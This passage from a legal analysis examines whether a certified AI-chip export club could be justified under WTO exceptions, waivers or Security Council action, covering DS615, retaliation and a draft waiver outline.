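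Jaffe considers the case a close call. He doubts even the claim under Article I:1, because no panel has applied that article to security-based export controls and governments have coordinated such controls since 1949. That year, the GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licences on security grounds, without deciding whether the licences breached Article I. But the article expressly covers products "destined for" other countries, so a chip club should expect a panel to find a breach and should prepare a defence.

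No WTO panel has ruled on a certified-chip club, so any view of how the exceptions would apply to one is an inference from rulings on other goods.

### Chips as military supply

The military exception in Article XXI(b)(ii) did little to help the diamond ban, but it fits chips better. It covers military supplies as well as arms, and a government can use it in peacetime. The panel on Hong Kong's origin marks said this exception covers an area of trade and does not depend on how serious a situation is. Jaffe therefore expects a less strict test than the one for emergencies, and thinks the United States would do better to rely on the military exception.

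Panels have never applied the exception. Ikeda (2021) proposes that they ask how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive and how widely used they are, and whether the country restricting them faces military tension. The United States has a good case against China on these criteria. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military and government bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban. A club would have almost no case against Country N, which has no disputes with other countries and whose chips go to banks and hospitals.

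Even against China, the exception's words "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" are a problem. An exporter who sells 10,000 chips to a Chinese online retailer is not trading for the purpose of supplying an army, though some of the chips may end up with one. Jaffe thinks evidence of such diversion is probably enough to justify a ban on ordinary commercial chips. That reading seems too generous if the ban covers every civilian buyer, because armies use most industrial goods. Czechoslovakia objected in 1949 that "[p]ractically everything may be a possible element of war potential". It lost the vote, but the members did not answer the objection. A licensing system that refused military buyers, their suppliers and anyone who would not account for their chips would fit the text much better than a general ban.

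The exception also offers little cover for the club's other rules. Country P doesn't deprive any army of supplies by refusing N's chips for its own civilian data centres, and the ban on products made with uncertified computing has even less to do with military supply. The Cato Institute notes that the services agreement, GATS, has a largely identical security exception. That exception could cover a ban on renting computing power to foreign militaries, but not a ban on renting it to N's hospitals.

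The club's declared purpose could weaken the defence further. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building an AI system that people cannot control, and the builder might well be a private company with no military customers. If the club publicly justified its ban by citing the danger from civilian laboratories, it would struggle to convince a panel that the ban was about military supplies.

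### AI risk and great-power rivalry as emergencies

Article XXI(b)(iii) covers action taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The exception concerns relations between governments, so it may not cover what most people would call an emergency, such as advanced AI that could kill very large numbers of people. N and P may both fear the technology and still be on excellent terms. But if N's government protected a laboratory that its neighbours considered an imminent threat and turned inspectors away, relations could come close to breakdown, and the exception might then cover measures against N while the crisis lasted.

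Rivalry between the United States and China comes closer to meeting the exception, but probably still falls short. Kim (2025), writing about American subsidies for chip factories, reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations, though the panel on Hong Kong's origin marks would also have accepted a near-breakdown. The two governments have not broken off relations. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry criticized the new American restrictions on rented chips as contrary to understandings between the two presidents, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026).

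A permanent certification scheme would also be hard to justify by an emergency, because emergencies end. If the United States and China founded the club together, their treaty would be evidence that the emergency had eased. American officials would reply that no panel may examine these questions, but panels have rejected that view.

### What P would have to prove about danger to life

The exception for human life in Article XX(b) fits the club's purpose better. An uncontrolled AI system could harm people in P no matter where it was built. P would therefore be protecting its own population, like the parties to the Montreal Protocol, and could avoid most of the argument about protecting lives abroad.

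P would still need evidence, but it would not have to wait for AI researchers to agree. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body did not require France to put a number on the risk, and it allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. In the Brazilian tyre case, the Appellate Body accepted that a government can show how a measure will help by using projections or by reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence. It gave climate policies as an example of measures whose results take time to appear.

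These rulings help a government that acts before a disaster. But asbestos had already killed thousands of workers when France banned it, and P may have no comparable record of harm. A panel would want to see tests in which AI systems gave people real help with, say, making a pathogen, or took harmful action that their operators could not stop. It would also want to know why the danger begins at the ban's computing threshold. Surveys of worried experts would show that the fear is sincere, but they would not show where to set the threshold. An export ban with a floor, such as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose, would be easier to defend, because N's hospital could still buy the few chips it needs to read scans.

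P would have to restrain its own companies too. In 2014 China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earths. It had defended the quotas as conservation, but the panel rejected that defense because it concluded that they served industrial policy. If companies in P could train any system they liked while companies in N could buy no chips at all, a panel would suspect the club of the same motive. China already alleges in DS615 that the United States wants to preserve its technological lead.

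N would also ask P to accept equivalent safeguards, as the United States had to do for shrimp. P could reasonably ask more of N than a shrimp importer could, because a chip remains dangerous after the sale. Its safety depends on who uses it later, which a record of its past, like a diamond certificate, cannot show. P could insist that N keep a register, admit inspectors to its data centres and regulate dangerous training. If N agreed to all this without joining the club, P would have no safety reason to refuse to sell.

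Better hardware would make a total export ban harder to defend. Once a chip can report its location and block forbidden work, P could sell one to N's hospital with little risk, and N would argue to the panel that such a sale is a less restrictive alternative. Trager and colleagues' view that chip controls are "prima facie" compatible with WTO rules therefore seems right for a narrow club that accepts equivalent safeguards, but too optimistic for one that refuses every outsider.

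### What other governments could grant

The exceptions are most useful against a military rival or a country that refuses inspection, and least useful against N if it is peaceful and offers good safeguards. A waiver would help in that case, because P would no longer have to justify excluding N. But the club can get one only if no WTO member objects.

WTO members still approve small waivers. In July 2025, during a worldwide quarrel over American tariffs, they let the United States keep its trade preferences for Caribbean countries until September 2030. The date appears in a General Council agenda reproduced by Kanth (2025) in *WTO*, a report for Third World Network. Few members lost anything by agreeing, and the diamond waiver passed for much the same reason.

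A chip waiver would harm outsiders far more than the diamond waiver did, and any one of them could block it. In December 2024, 126 members supported adding an investment agreement to the WTO's rulebook, but the membership did not reach consensus, according to the WTO's *General Council Chair welcomes “significant progress” in dispute settlement reform talks*. By the ministerial conference of March 2026, only India still opposed the agreement, according to The Indian Express' *India was against plurilateral deals. Is that stance shifting after BRICS summit?* (2026). India kept it out of the rulebook even though it would not have cut India off from any goods.

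The investment text is a plurilateral agreement, which under Article II:3 of the WTO Agreement binds only the members that accept it. A chip club could propose one too, but it would need as much support as for a waiver and get less protection. Members can add a plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rulebook "exclusively by consensus", and N would keep its claims if it did not accept the agreement.

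Members can also sign a treaty outside the WTO, though even this can cause friction. In October 2026 the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of a separate agreement on electronic commerce, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The club needs its own treaty anyway, to settle what its members owe one another, and members could use it to promise not to sue each other over registers, inspections or quotas. In its 2015 ruling in a dispute between Guatemala and Peru, the Appellate Body did not rule out such promises, but it required a member to make clear that it was giving up its right to sue, so the treaty should name the WTO claims it covers. Outsiders could make the same promise in exchange for chips, but it would bind only those who made it.

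A vote could override an objector. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the 27 EU states would start with 30 votes and need 95 more from the other 135 members to reach the required 125. Most of those members buy chips but make no advanced ones, so they would be voting for a system that could later exclude them. Forcing a vote would also break the WTO's habit, more than 30 years old, of deciding by consensus.

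China, Russia, Britain, France or the United States could veto a Security Council decision, but India or Brazil could not. The Council has regulated a class of goods worldwide before. In resolution 1540 of April 2004, it ordered all states to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including their export. China treats that resolution as a legitimate basis for export controls. In DS615, it contrasted the 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 that rest on internationally recognised agreements and resolutions, including resolution 1540.

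A similar order on AI chips would bring the ban under Article XXI(c), the exception for duties under the UN Charter, but the exception might not cover Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the United Nations, so it has no duties as a UN member under the Charter. No panel has considered whether Taiwan could rely on the exception. A waiver would cover Taiwan like any other WTO member.

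### A treaty that includes the United States and China

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and many smaller countries accept a common certification. N stays out, and India does too at first. The diamond precedent suggests that this club should request a waiver well before its bans begin. The exceptions would give it little legal protection against peaceful outsiders, and China, which would have the strongest motive to block a waiver for an American-led club, would be among the countries requesting this one.

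The United States might hesitate to ask for a waiver, since it maintains that the WTO should not review security measures. A disclaimer on legality, like the one that satisfied the EC in the diamond waiver, could let American officials accept a chip waiver without conceding that they needed one.

India would be the most likely obstacle. In a September 2026 submission, it argued that staying out of a plurilateral agreement "should not prejudice the rights or interests of non-participating members", according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). A closed trading club is designed to put outsiders at a disadvantage. To win India's consent, the sponsors would probably have to guarantee chips for ordinary civilian use and help developing countries meet the certification standards. These concessions would weaken the pressure to join, but the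 club would keep control of the large installations that worry its members most.

If India still refused, the Security Council would be a sensible fallback for the sponsors. The United States and China would no longer have a reason to veto an order binding every UN member, though Russia might veto it. Such an order would be much harsher than a waiver, because N would have to apply the ban as well as be subject to it.

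The waiver would still leave the club exposed to non-violation complaints, in which outsiders seek compensation for lawful measures. It would also expire, and consensus to renew it would be harder to get if a major party had left the treaty. If China withdrew in the fourth year, for example, it would become an outsider with the power to block renewal. Outsiders could also respond in ways the waiver would not cover, such as refusing land and electricity to the club's cloud companies or stopping exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

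### An outline for a chip waiver

A chip waiver could take most of its structure from the diamond waiver. The diamond waiver had to cover only two bans on goods, whereas a chip waiver would also have to cover services and technical standards.

| Clause | What a chip waiver could provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | Suspend GATT Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1, and Article V on transit | Diamond waiver; adding transit is an inference |
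| Chip standards | For uncertified chips, suspend GATT Article III:4 and Articles 2.1, 2.2 and 5.1 of the TBT Agreement | Inference |
| Services | Suspend GATS Article II:1 for renting out AI computing | Inference |
| Measures covered | Those necessary to carry out the chip and cloud bans above a stated amount of computing | "Necessary" is in the diamond waiver; the floor is an inference |
| Certifying body | An agency named in the waiver, which may update technical tests but not add new kinds of goods | Belfield and Trager and colleagues propose agencies; the limit is an inference |
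| Opt-in | Any WTO member gains cover by notifying the WTO | Diamond waiver |
| Route to join | Open to every WTO member, with a decision and written reasons within a year | Inference from the shrimp and tuna rulings |
| Equivalent safeguards | Outsiders that accept the same registers and inspections may buy certified chips for civilian use | Inference from the shrimp rulings |
| Consultation | Talks, then the General Council, with the right to sue preserved; an arbitrator sets any compensation | Diamond waiver; the arbitrator is an inference |
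| End date | Four years, with any extension requested a year ahead | Inference |
| Review | Yearly, using published figures on licences, refusals and pending applications | Article IX:4 requires the review; the figures are an inference |

Because of the banana ruling, the waiver has to name every obligation it suspends. China's complaint is a useful checklist of these. It also invokes GATT Article X and GATS Article VI, on publishing rules and applying them fairly, but the waiver should leave both in force because a safety club has no need to breach them. The waiver also should not cover the ban on products made with uncertified computing, because members would be unlikely to agree to suspend their rights over an unknown share of everything they sell.

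Feichtner explains that a waiver request goes to the council responsible for the obligation, so the sponsors would need to apply to both the goods and the services councils. Members have already granted a services waiver, in 2011, which allows preferences for services from the least-developed countries until the end of 2030.

The certifying body needs some freedom to change the computing limit, because one that suits the chips of 2027 may be useless by 2031. But it should not be able to extend the ban to new goods, because the treaty's parties would then be changing a WTO decision without the other members' agreement. The opt-in clause should say "any Member", as the diamond waiver does, and the certifying body should be able to certify a customs territory such as Taiwan as well as a state.

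A yearly review achieves little if nobody prepares for it. In December 2025 the General Council listed the diamond waiver for review under item 32 of a 35-item agenda, together with six other waivers. Published figures would at least let N show how many of its hospitals the club had refused. The four-year term is a compromise, since a longer one would outlast the technology and a shorter one would give objectors more chances to bargain.

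### A club that shuts out a major trading power

If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU formed the club without China, China could refuse consensus on a waiver in the WTO and veto a decision in the Security Council. Asking for a waiver could even do harm, because China could quote the sponsors' explanation of why they needed one in a dispute. If members never adopted the waiver, there would be no preamble to disclaim that explanation.

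The club should therefore write its rules to fit the exceptions. It should base refusals to China on military supply, buyer by buyer where it can, and keep the evidence for each. It should test chips from every manufacturer, including China's, and drop the product ban. It could keep a cloud ban that applied to data centres on members' territory, since GATS does little to protect foreign customers. Members should promise not to sue one another, and should offer third countries chips on safe terms so that China has fewer allies in a case. These recommendations are inferences from the panel rulings. The ban on ordinary civilian sales to China would remain legally weak whatever the club did.

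A certified-chip club would find it harder to exclude India or Brazil lawfully. Neither country could veto a Security Council decision, but the club would struggle to find nine governments willing to treat a peaceful democracy's data centres as a threat to peace. The military exception would be of little use without military tension, and the life exception would fail if the country offered adequate safeguards. Legally, the club would probably do best to admit the country or sell it chips under inspection.

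A large country excluded from the club may retaliate directly instead of going to the WTO. Jaffe reports that in December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, explicitly in retaliation for chip controls, and that their prices rose. In 2025 the United States agreed to a one-year pause on a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in exchange China relaxed some of its controls on minerals. They made this deal without a WTO ruling. In November 2026 China was again threatening countermeasures, this time over rented chips.

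Exclusion also redirects trade. In 2019 South Korea brought a WTO complaint against Japan's controls on chemicals used in chipmaking, then withdrew it in 2023 without a ruling. A study that Jaffe cites found that the controls sharply cut trade in those chemicals between the two countries, while both traded more with the United States. South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China also rose. A chip club that drove N to Chinese suppliers could no longer monitor N's computing, and a waiver could not prevent that.

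### Whether cover matters while appeals go unheard

DS615 is good evidence that trade law does not restrain the largest powers much. *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究*, a Chinese law journal article on the security exceptions, observes that filing the complaint did not stop the United States from tightening its chip rules in October 2023 and again in March 2024. More restrictions followed in December 2024. If China won before a panel, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. On this view, a club led by Washington would gain little from months of negotiation in Geneva and would be worse off if India or anyone else could set conditions.

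The argument is much weaker for the club's other members. The EU and Japan belong to the interim arrangement for appeal arbitration, as do China, Brazil and Singapore. China could therefore challenge a European ban on exporting ASML's machines and obtain a final, enforceable ruling, which it could not get against the United States. The club cannot work without those machines. A government that expects to lose such a case may hesitate to join, or may write exceptions into its law that let chips through.

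An appeal into the void also no longer guarantees safety from retaliation. Since 2021, EU law has allowed countermeasures against a country that blocks a panel report this way, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Small countries have fewer ways to retaliate, so the legal certainty of a waiver matters most to them, as Feichtner argued about diamonds.

The WTO's appeal system may also recover during the life of the club. The WTO (2026) reports that members were discussing reform on four tracks in October 2026, including decision-making. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in the talks but little prospect of agreement so far, so the club's founders can't count on a working appeal court soon. But a chip treaty might have to last for decades, and they would take a considerable risk by assuming that nobody could ever enforce a ruling against them.
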